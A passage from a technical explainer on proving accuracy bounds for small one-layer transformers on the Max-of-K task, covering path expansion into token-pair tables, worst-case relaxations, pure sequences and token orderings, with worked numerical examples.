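# Shortening proofs about transformers by checking a few tokens at a time

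## What is to be proved, and why checking every input costs too much

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and assigns a score to each possible output. Almost all current language models are transformers. People usually test such a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the correct answers, but this doesn't establish how it performs on other inputs. A proof of performance is a mathematical argument that one trained network, with its particular weights, has an accuracy over the whole set of inputs of at least some number, called the accuracy bound.

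The simplest such proof consists of running the network on every input. This works when there are few inputs, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added token, so the method soon becomes impractical. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs using the structure of the transformer and mechanistic interpretability, the practice of reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. They chose very small transformers and a very simple task because they first wanted to know whether it is possible to reason about a model's behaviour with less computation than brute force requires.

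### The task and the model

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest number in a list of K numbers. In the main case, the list holds four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each number is one token, so the vocabulary has 64 tokens. For example, the correct output for [5, 60, 12, 9] is 60.

The model stores an embedding for each token, a vector of 32 numbers learned in training. It also stores a vector of the same length for each of the four positions in the list, and it adds each position's vector to the embedding of the token there. The four resulting vectors, one per position, make up the residual stream, and later parts of the network add their results to it.

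Attention then moves information between positions. Only the output at the last position counts as the model's answer, so it is enough to follow what happens there. The attention head multiplies the last position's vector by one learned matrix to get a "query", and every position's vector by another to get a "key". The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of 32, is the attention score of that key's position. A function called softmax turns the four scores a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ into weights:

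wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃))

The weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The head multiplies each position's vector by two more matrices, averages the results using these weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at the last position. A final matrix converts the resulting vector into 64 output scores (logits), one for each number from 0 to 63. The model's answer is the number with the highest score.

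So the answer is right exactly when every wrong number scores below the true maximum. A wrong token's logit difference is its score minus the correct token's score, so on the input above, all 63 logit differences must be negative.

The models of Gross and colleagues have one layer with one attention head, whereas full-size transformers have many layers with several heads each. The small models also have no bias terms, and they omit the MLPs (small conventional networks applied at each position after attention) and layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors between steps) found in full-size transformers. Each model's matrices contain 8,320 weights in total. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible ones, and took under an hour on a single processor. The team trained 151 models from different random seeds. The models' mean accuracy over all possible inputs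 was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, so the average model gets roughly 13,000 of the nearly 17 million possible inputs wrong.

### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

The theorem has a general form. Let t be an input sequence, M(t) the model's output on it, l the correct answer, and f a function that scores the output. The claim is

average of f(l, M(t)) over all inputs ≥ b

where b is a specific number. For the Max-of-K models f is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and all sequences count equally, so the left-hand side is plain accuracy. The same template fits other scoring functions and other distributions of inputs.

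A proof of this claim has two parts. One is a computation, C, which takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a general argument, Q, which shows that for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's accuracy. Running C on a particular model gives b, and the record of that run is the certificate. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview, Gross explains that C is an ordinary PyTorch program, while Q is at present a pen-and-paper proof that could also be written in a proof assistant. Since Q holds for all weights, nobody has to redo it for a new model of the same architecture, even a badly trained one, for which C returns a low b.

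This division also makes running time a reasonable measure of proof length. Q is a fixed text, and Gross and colleagues argue that any reasonable Q is much shorter than even the list of the model's weights. Nearly all the length is therefore in the certificate, which records a computation step by step, so its length is roughly proportional to the computation's running time. They report length both as a formula for how running time grows with the size of the model and the input, and as an estimated count of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Both measures count only the work of checking the proof, not the hours researchers spend studying the network to find it.

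Their measure of tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. A value of 1 means that the proof loses nothing.

These proofs still have a gap, because Q concerns real numbers but a computer runs both C and the model in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the rounding error, but they leave that to future work.

Proving that accuracy is at least 0 doesn't require looking at the model. The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence and returns the exact accuracy, with a tightness of 1. Running the model on only some of the sequences gives bounds in between. For example, running it on half of them, chosen so that it gets them right, proves a bound of 50%. As Gross points out in the interview, the bound from this method rises linearly with compute until it reaches the true accuracy. A cleverer proof is interesting only if it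 gives a better bound for the same compute. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that applies the approach to small language models, starts from the same brute-force baseline and treats the length of a proof as a measure of how well its author understands the network.

### Assuming the worst

The half-and-half proof is valid because it counts every unchecked sequence as wrong. This is an example of pessimising, which means replacing a quantity that one does not know, or does not want to spend time checking, with the value that is worst for the claim. Interpretability researchers use a related method called ablation. They overwrite the parts of a network that their explanation leaves out, often with zeros or average values, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that uses the worst possible values instead.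 If the model still answers correctly with those values, the parts left out of the explanation cannot make its answer wrong.

Pessimising one sequence at a time would save little computation, since there would be as many sequences as before. The saving comes from combining it with a relaxation, which is a larger and simpler set of cases that includes all the real ones. For example, the last token of a sequence affects the attention scores, and its vector also goes straight to the output through the residual stream. A relaxation might allow a different token in each of these two roles. Every real input is still in the enlarged set, as a case where the two tokens are the same. If the model passes on the whole enlarged set, it therefore passes on all real inputs.

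A relaxation can make the bound b less tight, because the worst case in the enlarged set may be one that no real sequence can produce. The proof then has to count some correct answers as wrong, so b can be too low but never too high. Most of the skill in this kind of proof goes into choosing a relaxation that takes little compute to check without lowering b too much.

### Why a random sample is not enough

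If only average accuracy matters, a proof may be unnecessary, because a random sample of 10,000 sequences estimates an accuracy of 0.9992 with a standard error of about 0.0003. But this estimate does not show which inputs the model fails on. A model could fail on every input in a small, important group and still do very well on a random sample.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose architecture allows researchers to extract the learned computation as readable Python code. One extracted program, which labels each value in a list with the number of times it appears, got every sequence in its sampled test set right. The paper uses this program to illustrate that even a perfect score on sampled tests does not guarantee correctness. It uses a formal verifier instead, but the computation required limits the correctness checks to small sets of inputs.

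Choosing test examples carefully does not avoid this problem either, at least in the worst case. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many labelled examples one needs to be certain, from behaviour alone, that a model computes exactly the intended function. They choose some of the input bits and group all inputs into blocks by the values of those bits. For each block, they construct a "deceiver", a transformer that agrees with the intended function everywhere except somewhere inside that block. The blocks do not overlap, so each example can rule out at most one deceiver, and the tester needs at least one example from every block. The number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of bits chosen. The deceivers need only one extra attention head and six extra coordinates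 in the residual stream, so allowing slightly larger models is enough to make certification exponentially hard.

That theorem concerns Boolean functions and a simplified form of attention, and it requires exact equality, which is stronger than an accuracy bound. But its main lesson still applies, which is that the difficulty comes from treating the model as a black box. Someone who can read the weights can see whether the extra head is there.

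The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a fair objection to the Max-of-K theorem on the same grounds. If the worry is rare and serious failure, a bound on average accuracy seems the wrong thing to prove. Gross replied that the proofs sort the inputs into groups, bound the worst case within each group, and then combine the groups using a weight for each. One can change those weights, or demand that no group fails, without changing the method. He added that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

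### The cost of running every sequence

The vocabulary has v tokens, each sequence has k tokens, and the model's vectors have d dimensions. In the main case, v is 64, k is 4 and d is 32. There are vᵏ possible sequences, or 64⁴ = 16,777,216 in the main case. One run of the model takes on the order of vkd operations, roughly the number needed to multiply a k-by-v table marking the token at each position by the v-by-d embedding matrix. The brute-force proof therefore takes O(vᵏ⁺¹kd) operations, where the O notation leaves out constant factors.

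Those factors make about a thousandfold difference. With the values above, the expression inside the O comes to 2³⁷, while Gross and colleagues report about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs for the brute-force proof. The formula shows how the computation grows, not how many operations it takes. The proof is still easy to run at this size, and Gross says in the AXRP interview that it takes a minute or a minute and a half. The team chose sequences of four because that was the longest length at which they could run the brute-force proof.

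The method fails because each added token multiplies the number of sequences by 64. The table shows the estimated computation required at the lengths the team studied, next to the number of ways to choose three tokens from the vocabulary, which is the same at every length.

| Sequence length k | Possible sequences | FLOPs for the brute-force proof | Triples of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ | 262,144 |
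| 5 | 1,073,741,824 | 2⁵⁴ | 262,144 |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 262,144 |
| 20 | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 262,144 |

The team estimates that the last of these computations would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Doubling the vocabulary to 128 at length 10 raises the compute required from 2⁸⁶ to 2⁹⁶. Nobody knows the models' exact accuracy on the longer sequences, so Gross and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and corrects for the imbalance. Any figure for tightness at those lengths therefore has an estimate in its denominator, but the bound b does not depend on that estimate.

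### Terms that involve only a few tokens

The last column of the table suggests a way to avoid checking every input. Take the input [5, 60, 12, 9] again. The attention score that the last position gives to the token 60 depends only on the tokens 9 and 60 and on the position of the 60 in the list. Adding sixteen more tokens in front would not change which tokens it depends on. Since there are only 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs of tokens, one could compute the token part of every such score in advance and store it in a table. Once a token receives a given weight, what it adds to the output scores depends only on the token itself and its position.

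A term of this kind is a low-order interaction because it depends on only one, two or three tokens, however long the sequence is. In these models, everything the attention layer feeds into softmax, and everything it averages afterwards, consists of such terms. Each term therefore has 64, 4,096 or 262,144 cases to check, whether the sequence has 4 tokens or 20. Gross says that he started by limiting the number of cases to the cube of the vocabulary size, or to the square, and then looked at how much of the network's behaviour he could capture by splitting the inputs into that many cases.

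Softmax makes it hard to check only a few tokens at a time, because each weight has the scores of all positions in its denominator and so depends on the entire sequence. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 gave the first position a weight of 0.61. Raising only the fourth score from 0 to 2 lowers the first weight to 0.40, although nothing about the first position has changed. The same can happen to the token 60. Its score against the last token may be high, but its weight may still be too small if the other tokens in the list also have high scores. A check on one pair of tokens therefore proves nothing about a full sequence without a further argument about how softmax combines the scores. To get a proof shorter than brute force this way, one has to find conditions under which correct behaviour on every choice of two or three tokens guarantees correct behaviour on all the sequences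 that can be built from them.

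## Rewriting one attention layer as tables of token pairs

Most of the work in an attention layer is matrix multiplication, and much of it can be done before choosing an input. The results are stored in tables, so running the model is mostly a matter of looking up entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of analysing transformers, and Gross and colleagues applied it to the Max-of-K models. The rewriting uses only ordinary algebra and leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

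### Multiplying out the model

Let E be the matrix of token embeddings, with one row per token, and P the matrix of position vectors, with one row per position. If the list is t₀, t₁, t₂, t₃, then the vector at position i is

hᵢ = E[tᵢ] + P[i]

where the square brackets pick out a row. Q, K, V and O are the head's four matrices, each 32 by 32: Q for queries, K for keys, and V and O for the vectors it averages. U is the final matrix, with 32 rows and 64 columns.

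The query is then h₃Q and the key of position i is hᵢK, so the attention score, in matrix notation where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, is

aᵢ = h₃ Q Kᵀ hᵢᵀ / √32

With the softmax weights w₀ to w₃, the vector at the last position becomes

h₃ + Σ wᵢ hᵢ V O

where Σ adds up the four positions. The last step multiplies this by U. Since multiplication distributes over addition, one can multiply each part separately:

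output scores = h₃ U + Σ wᵢ hᵢ V O U

The model computes its answer in stages, but this equation describes it as a sum of separate routes from input to output. Elhage and colleagues call the step path expansion. The term h₃U is the direct path, in which the last token affects the output without passing through the attention head. The term hᵢVOU is the output-value circuit, which determines what a position adds to the output scores if it receives attention. The weights come from h₃QKᵀhᵢᵀ, the query-key circuit. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns instead of rows, so the same products appear in reverse order in their paper.)

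Q and K appear in these equations only as the product QKᵀ, and V and O only as VO. One can therefore describe the whole layer by its inputs and outputs, without the queries, keys and other intermediate vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that running a transformer this way would be very inefficient. The advantage of this description is that the remaining products connect tokens directly to tokens, and people know what tokens mean.

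Elhage and colleagues take their own examples from language models, which predict the next token of a text. A language model with no attention layers would have only the direct path, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An attention head adds information from earlier in the text. How much attention an earlier token gets depends on that token and the current one, while its effect on the prediction depends on that token and the predicted one. No part of the head handles all three together, and Elhage and colleagues found that this leads to characteristic mistakes. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This restriction is a drawback for a language model, but it makes short proofs possible because two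 tables of pairs are enough to describe how the head handles any three tokens.

### Separating tokens from positions

The products above still mix tokens with positions, because each vector hᵢ is the sum of an embedding and a position vector. For the query, which always comes from the last position, one can account for this by adding P[3] to every row of E in advance to get a matrix E′.

On the other side, the attended token can be anywhere in the list. The obvious approach is to multiply out E[tᵢ] + P[i], which gives one term for the token and one for the position. Gross and colleagues first move the average of the four position vectors from P to E. They define

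Ē[t] = E[t] + average of the rows of P

P̂[i] = P[i] − average of the rows of P

so that Ē[tᵢ] + P̂[i] is still equal to hᵢ. One could move any other vector in the same way and the equations would stay exact. The average is a good choice because it keeps the position terms small. Suppose the four positions contributed 10, 11, 10 and 9 to some score. Moving the average of 10 into the token term leaves position terms of 0, 1, 0 and −1. A proof that assumes the worst about the order of the tokens then gives away much less than it would with terms of around 10.

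With these definitions, the model becomes

aᵢ = (EQKE[t₃, tᵢ] + EQKP[t₃, i]) / √32

output scores = EU[t₃] + Σ wᵢ (EVOU[tᵢ] + PVOU[i])

The names of the five tables list the matrices that one multiplies to get them.

| Table | Product | Rows × columns | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E′ Q Kᵀ Ēᵀ | 64 × 64 | for a last token and an attended token: the token part of the attention score |
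| EQKP | E′ Q Kᵀ P̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | for a last token and a position: the correction to the score for that position |
| EVOU | Ē V O U | 64 × 64 | for an attended token and an output token: what full attention to the first adds to the score of the second |
| PVOU | P̂ V O U | 4 × 64 | for a position and an output token: the correction to that addition |
| EU | E′ U | 64 × 64 | for a last token and an output token: what the direct path adds to the output token's score |

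EQKE, EVOU and EU are pair tables, with one entry for each pair of tokens. The other two tables have one entry for each combination of token and position. The tables here omit the division by √32, which Gross and colleagues include in some of their definitions.

For the input [5, 60, 12, 9], the last token is 9, so the attention scores come from columns 5, 60, 12 and 9 of row 9 of EQKE, and from row 9 of EQKP. Softmax turns these scores into four weights. The model uses the weights to average rows 5, 60, 12 and 9 of EVOU, does the same with the four rows of PVOU, and adds row 9 of EU; no other table entries affect the output.

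### How large the tables are

The five tables have 3 × 64² + 2 × 64 × 4 = 12,800 entries, more than the model's 8,320 weights, so rewriting the model this way does not compress it. The tables are larger because the model stores E and U once and reuses them, while the tables contain each combination separately.

But the tables are far smaller than the set of inputs, with about 1,300 possible inputs for every entry. Each extra position in the list adds only 128 entries, 64 in EQKP and 64 in PVOU, while it multiplies the number of inputs by 64. At length 20 the tables would have 14,848 entries, for about 1.3 × 10³⁶ inputs. The tables also take little compute. The final matrix product for each pair table takes 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 multiplications, compared with 2⁴⁷ operations for the brute-force proof.

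Vocabulary size matters much more than input length, because the pair tables grow with the square of the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each head's output-value table had around 2.5 billion entries. They compare knowing these tables to having a large database and knowing how to query it. How the layer works is no longer a mystery, but the tables contain far too much for a person to keep in mind. This is less of a problem for a proof, since a computer can go through the entries, but the time it takes still counts towards the proof's length.

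### What the trained tables contain

Everything so far holds for any weights, including random ones. To find out what training had produced, Gross and colleagues plotted the five tables of one model, formed a hypothesis about each, and then computed summary statistics for all 151 models. The ± figures below are standard deviations across those models.

They found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, and that this hardly depends on the last token. The evidence comes from a singular value decomposition of EQKE, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and by a size, the singular value. The column and the row have length one, so the singular value shows how much the part contributes. In EQKE the first singular value is about 7,800 ± 380 and the second only 13 ± 3, so the first part accounts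 for nearly everything in the table.

The column of this first part has one number for each possible last token. If the last token made no difference, all 64 numbers would be equal, and since the column has length one, each would be 1/8, or 0.125. The measured value is 0.1243 ± 0.0003. The row has one number for each attended token, and these numbers rise steadily from the smallest token to the largest. After the division by √32, the attention score rises by an average of 1.236 ± 0.056 each time the attended token increases by one. Softmax takes exponentials of the scores, so each step multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the list [5, 60, 12, 9], the 60 is 48 steps above the next largest token, so it gets almost all of the attention.

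The independence from the last token isn't perfect. Faint bands in the plot of EQKE indicate that the model favours large numbers more strongly with some last tokens than with others. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the weights, so only differences within a row of the table matter. As Elhage and colleagues note, entries for different queries are not directly comparable.

EVOU shows that the head mostly copies the token it attends to. Row 60, for example, has its largest entry in column 60, so attention to a 60 raises the score of the answer 60 more than that of any other answer. Entries off the diagonal are on average 21.68 ± 0.83 lower than the diagonal entry. The pattern fails for the smallest tokens, since the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for tokens above 6.6 ± 1.2. This affects few inputs, because only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, about 0.01% of the total,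 consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. Even if the average model got all of these wrong, they would make up less than a fifth of its roughly 13,000 errors, so most of the errors must have some other cause.

Copying also seems to be common in language models. Elhage and colleagues classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. They used a summary statistic based on the eigenvalues of the output-value table, and they warn that a table can score well on it without copying every token. The proof doesn't depend on how copying is defined, because the certificate uses the actual entries of EVOU. The description "the head copies" helps a researcher decide what to check, but the proof doesn't assume it.

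The remaining tables have small entries. In EQKP they average 0.31 ± 0.18 after division by √32, about a quarter of the effect of raising a token by one. When Gross and colleagues set this table to zero, the models' mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The order of the list therefore has almost no influence on attention, which makes sense because the task doesn't depend on order. PVOU also has a negligible effect.

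The entries of EU have an average size of 2.54 ± 0.20, roughly an eighth of the typical gap in EVOU. They mainly give larger answers a slightly higher score, whatever the last token is. This is a reasonable bias to learn from random lists, because 63 is the maximum about 6% of the time and 0 is the maximum only if all four numbers are 0. EU also slightly raises the score of the last token.

The trained model attends to the largest number and copies it. The test with EQKP supports this description only for average accuracy, so a proof still has to include the small tables or assume the worst about them. The description is useful because it suggests where a researcher can assume the worst without weakening the proof's result much.

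### What still depends on the whole list

To prove that an answer is right, one needs the logit differences, and these also have a simple form in terms of the tables. Let m be the correct answer and j a wrong one. For each token t and each position i, define

v(t) = EVOU[t, j] − EVOU[t, m]

p(i) = PVOU[i, j] − PVOU[i, m]

A negative v(t) means that attention to t favours the correct answer over j. The logit difference is then

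Δ(j) = EU[t₃, j] − EU[t₃, m] + Σ wᵢ (v(tᵢ) + p(i))

The logit difference is the contribution of the direct path plus a weighted average of table entries, with weights from softmax. Computing it for the wrong answer 12 on the input [5, 60, 12, 9] takes 26 entries: four each from EQKE and EQKP for the weights, eight each from EVOU and PVOU, and two from EU. Gross and colleagues work with logit differences instead of the final answer partly because the contributions of the different routes through the model add up in them, so one can bound each route separately and add the bounds. The same quantities appear in the formula for log-loss, the usual measure of error in training, so much of the work would carry over to a proof about log-loss.

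The difficulty is in the weights. Written out in full, the attention part of Δ(j) is a fraction:

Σ exp(aᵢ) (v(tᵢ) + p(i)) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃))

Each term in the numerator involves only the last token, the token at position i, the correct answer and the wrong answer being considered, but the denominator still involves every token in the list.

Elhage and colleagues describe a way around this for understanding a model's behaviour on one input. In their thought experiment, one runs the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and reusing them the second time. With the weights fixed, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens, so one can read each token's contribution from the tables. But the recorded weights belong to that one input, and a proof has to cover all inputs. Work on larger models is also limited by leaving out how the weights arise.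 According to a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Elhage and colleagues published their paper, one method for tracing influence through a transformer omits the attention computations, and many questions about them are still open.

A calculation with the average values from the trained models shows why the tables alone are not enough. We assume that each step up in token value multiplies attention by 3.44, that every diagonal entry of EVOU is 21.7 higher than the others in its row, and that the position tables and the direct path contribute nothing. The lists [60, 60, 60, 59] and [59, 60, 59, 59] both end in 59 and contain only 59s and 60s, so they use the same entries of the pair tables.

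In the first list, the three 60s together receive 91% of the attention, and the logit difference for the wrong answer 59 is about −17.9. In the second list, the single 60 receives 53%, and the logit difference is −1.5. The answer is still right, but the margin is smaller than a typical entry of EU, so the direct path could reverse it. With the same values and a list of one 60 and four 59s, the 60 would receive 46% of the attention, the logit difference would be +1.6, and the model would answer 59.

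The table entries for 59 and 60 are the same in all three cases, and only the number of copies of each token differs. Lists with more distinct tokens allow many more combinations, and a proof has to account for the worst one.

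## Reducing all sequences to a few extreme ones

A proof can compute the direct path's part of a logit difference exactly, since it depends only on the last token, the maximum and the wrong answer. The proof also needs an upper bound on the two softmax-weighted averages, of the token values v(t) and the position values p(i), that it can compute from only a few tokens. If the logit difference is negative with this bound in place of the averages, it is also negative for the actual list.

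### Putting all the weight on the worst token

The simplest limit comes from a basic fact about averages. If the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to one, then

max v − Σ wᵢvᵢ = Σ wᵢ(max v − vᵢ) ≥ 0

because no term on the right is negative. A weighted average is therefore highest when all the weight falls on the item with the highest value. A proof could use this to skip the attention computation altogether and assume that the head attends only to the worst token in the list.

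Gross and colleagues prove this fact as a warm-up (their Theorem 2) and point out that it gives an accuracy bound of 0%. For the list [5, 60, 12, 9] and the wrong answer 12, the worst case is full attention to the 12 and none to the 60. Since the head copies, 12 would then score about 21.7 higher than 60, using the average values from the trained models, and the answer would be wrong. The same happens with any list that contains a number other than its maximum. With a head that copies perfectly, only the 64 lists of four equal numbers would pass, or 0.0004% of the total.

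The trained models don't behave like this because softmax computes the weights from the tokens, so a 60 in the list always receives its share of the weight. There are at most 64⁴ possible weightings, one for each list, while the warm-up theorem allows for any weighting. A better relaxation still has to include all the weightings that real lists produce, but its worst cases should be few and quick to compute.

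### Changing two positions at a time

With the last token q fixed, each attention score is the sum of a token part and a position part, so its exponential is a product:

exp(aᵢ) = A(tᵢ) B(i)

A(t) = exp(EQKE[q, t] / √32)

B(i) = exp(EQKP[q, i] / √32)

This product is the position's raw weight, and softmax divides it by the total of all raw weights. Leaving the position values p(i) aside for now, the attention part of the logit difference is

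s = Σ A(tᵢ) B(i) v(tᵢ) / Σ A(tᵢ) B(i)

Gross and colleagues call s the sequence score. A high score is bad, because positive values favour the wrong answer.

Now choose two positions in a list and leave all the others as they are. Let g and h be the position parts B of the two chosen positions. Let D be the sum of the raw weights at the other positions, and C the sum of raw weight times value there. For two tokens x and y, write X for A(x) and Y for A(y). The scores with x in the first position and y in the second, with x in both, and with y in both are

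s(x, y) = (gX·v(x) + hY·v(y) + C) / (gX + hY + D)

s(x, x) = ((g + h)X·v(x) + C) / ((g + h)X + D)

s(y, y) = ((g + h)Y·v(y) + C) / ((g + h)Y + D)

The lemma that replaces the warm-up theorem (Lemma 8 in the paper) is that s(x, y) always lies between s(x, x) and s(y, y).

Gross and colleagues prove it by showing that s(x, x) − s(x, y) and s(y, y) − s(x, y) have opposite signs. A shorter proof starts by multiplying the numerator and denominator of s(x, x) by g/(g + h), and those of s(y, y) by h/(g + h), which changes neither fraction. The two numerators now add up to gX·v(x) + hY·v(y) + C, the numerator of s(x, y), and the two denominators add up to its denominator. Adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions gives a weighted average of the fractions, as long as both denominators are positive. They are positive here because exponentials are, so s(x, y) can't be above both of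 the other scores or below both.

This is the warm-up theorem applied to an average of whole-list scores instead of single-token values. Each list still contains the maximum, with the raw weight the model actually gives it, so the bound no longer falls to zero.

For example, suppose the rest of the list is one maximum token with raw weight 8 and value −4, and all position parts are 1. Token x has raw weight 1 and value 2, and token y has raw weight 3 and value 1.

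| Tokens in the two positions | Numerator | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | −32 + 2 + 2 = −28 | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | −2.8 |
| x, y | −32 + 2 + 3 = −27 | 8 + 1 + 3 = 12 | −2.25 |
| y, y | −32 + 3 + 3 = −26 | 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 | −1.86 |

The mixed list's score lies between those of the other two, as expected. Token y is worse than x, despite its lower value, because it takes more attention away from the maximum. A proof based only on the values would treat x as the worst case and conclude that the score can't exceed −2.8, but both lists containing y score higher than that.

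Tokens also have no fixed ranking from harmless to harmful. If the maximum had a raw weight of 0.5 instead of 8, two copies of x would give a score of 0.8 and two copies of y a score of 0.62, so x would be worse. When the maximum has a low raw weight, a token's harm depends less on how much attention it takes from the maximum and more on what it adds to the output.

### From mixed to pure sequences

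Applying the lemma to a full list requires deciding which positions may change. The last token must stay fixed because it supplies the query, and changing it would change every attention score. The copies of the maximum must also stay fixed, because the maximum defines the correct answer and protects against a wrong one. The remaining positions hold tokens below the maximum, and the lemma applies to any two of them.

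In the list [5, 60, 12, 31, 9], the 60 and the final 9 stay fixed. The first step compares the 5 with the 12. At least one of the lists [5, 60, 5, 31, 9] and [12, 60, 12, 31, 9] scores at least as high as the original. If the second does, comparing a 12 with the 31 then gives a list with either three 12s or one 12 and two 31s. Since there are finitely many lists, some list has the highest score, and repeated steps lead to a highest-scoring list in which all the changeable positions hold the same token.

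The fraction argument also gives this result in one step. Let G be the sum of B(i) over the changeable positions. For each of these positions, take the list in which its token fills all of them, and multiply the numerator and denominator of that list's score by B(i)/G. Adding up the numerators and the denominators gives exactly the score of the original list. The score of [5, 60, 12, 31, 9] is therefore a weighted average of the scores of three lists:

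- [5, 60, 5, 5, 9]
- [12, 60, 12, 12, 9]
- [31, 60, 31, 31, 9]

Gross and colleagues call lists like these pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three different tokens: the maximum, the last token and optionally one other token below the maximum, here called the filler. A pure sequence is adjacent to a list if it has the same maximum and last token as the list and contains only tokens from the list. This definition also admits sequences such as [60, 60, 60, 60, 9], but the argument needs only the three above.

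Theorem 7 in the paper combines the lemma with a rule for finding the worst filler. Let D now be the total raw weight of the fixed positions and C their total of raw weight times value. Filler x then gives a higher score than filler y exactly when

D(X·v(x) − Y·v(y)) − C(X − Y) + G·X·Y·(v(x) − v(y))

is positive. In the example with raw weights 8, 1 and 3, this comes to −8 − 64 + 6 = −66, so y is worse. (The rule as printed in the statement of Theorem 7 has an extra factor of X·Y in the last term, while the derivation in Lemma 9 gives the version here.) The slip doesn't affect the accuracy bounds, because the certificate tries every filler and never uses the rule.

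The argument so far covers one wrong answer at a time. The values v(t) depend on the wrong answer, so the worst filler may be 12 when the wrong answer is 12, and 31 when it is 31. Checking each pure sequence against all 63 wrong answers accounts for this. If every adjacent pure sequence has only negative logit differences, then for each wrong answer the original list's logit difference is at most the highest of several negative numbers. Ignoring position values, a model that is right on all the adjacent pure sequences is therefore right on the original list.

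The lemma holds for random weights as well as trained ones, and it doesn't require the head to copy or to prefer large numbers. It does need a single softmax average, and it can fail with two heads. The lemma also gives a lower limit, because the mixed list's score can't be below the lowest pure score. For this reason, Gross and colleagues expect that proving upper bounds on a model's accuracy would be straightforward.

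The converse does not hold, because the model can be right on a list but wrong on one of its adjacent pure sequences. For example, we can use the same average values from the trained models and assume that the direct path favours the answer 59 over 60 by 2.5. For the list [59, 60, 12, 59], the logit difference of the answer 59 is about −5.7 + 2.5 = −3.2, so the model is right. For the adjacent pure sequence [59, 60, 59, 59], it is about −1.5 + 2.5 = +1.0, so the model is wrong. The proof then has to count both lists as wrong, although the model fails only on the second.

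In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Gross and colleagues describe the groups slightly differently, by the maximum, the last token and the largest token below the maximum. Gross gave Filan the same description in the AXRP interview. If a model's attention rises with token size, the largest token below the maximum is a natural candidate for the worst filler. But the formal proof doesn't rely on that pattern, and it requires every filler in a list to pass.

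### The order of the tokens

Replacing mixed lists with pure ones does not determine where each token goes in the list. In a list of 20 numbers, there are up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to arrange the maximum and the filler in the first 19 positions. Gross and colleagues use the looser factor (k − 1)! in their main text, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ when k = 20.

Order affects the sequence score only through the position parts B(i). Suppose that x is at a position with part g and y at a position with part h. Swapping them changes the numerator of the score by (h − g)(X·v(x) − Y·v(y)) and the denominator by (h − g)(X − Y). If the score before the swap is s, the swap raises it exactly when (h − g)·K is positive, where

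K = X·v(x) − Y·v(y) − s(X − Y)

If the two tokens have the same raw weight, K has the same sign as v(x) − v(y), and the swap makes things worse when it moves the higher value to the position with more attention. If the raw weights differ, the swap also changes how much attention the rest of the list gets, and this effect can be the larger one. Either way, K depends on the two tokens and the current score but not on the two positions.

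This rules out most orders. Suppose that, with the positions sorted by B(i), a y lies between two x's. Swapping the y with the x below it moves an x to a position with more attention, while swapping it with the x above it moves an x to a position with less. The factor h − g therefore has opposite signs in the two cases, while K is the same. If K is nonzero, one swap raises the score and the other lowers it, so the original order is neither the best nor the worst. If K is zero, neither swap changes the score, and one can rearrange these tokens freely. So in some worst order, all copies of each token are next to each other when the positions are sorted by attention, though not necessarily in the list itself. This is Theorem 4 in the paper.

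Suppose a sequence has one maximum with raw weight 8 and value −4, and two fillers, each with raw weight 1 and value 2. Its three positions multiply the raw weights by 1, 1.5 and 2. The score is −2.17 with the maximum in the weakest position, −2.8 in the middle one and −3.19 in the strongest. The middle arrangement, which separates the two fillers, scores between the other two.

In a pure sequence, only the maxima and the fillers can change places, since the last token stays where it is. This leaves two orders to check for each number of fillers, one with the maxima in the positions that get the least attention and one with the maxima in those that get the most. The first is normally worse, but the second can be worse if the last token favours the correct answer more strongly than the maximum does, because the maximum then takes attention away from it. For example, suppose a sequence has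 one maximum and one filler with the same numbers as above, plus a last token with raw weight 8 and value −20, and the two movable positions have parts 1 and 2. The score is −10.4 with the maximum in the weaker position and −8.9, which is worse, with it in the stronger one. The proof therefore computes the score for both orders and keeps the higher one.

### The position values

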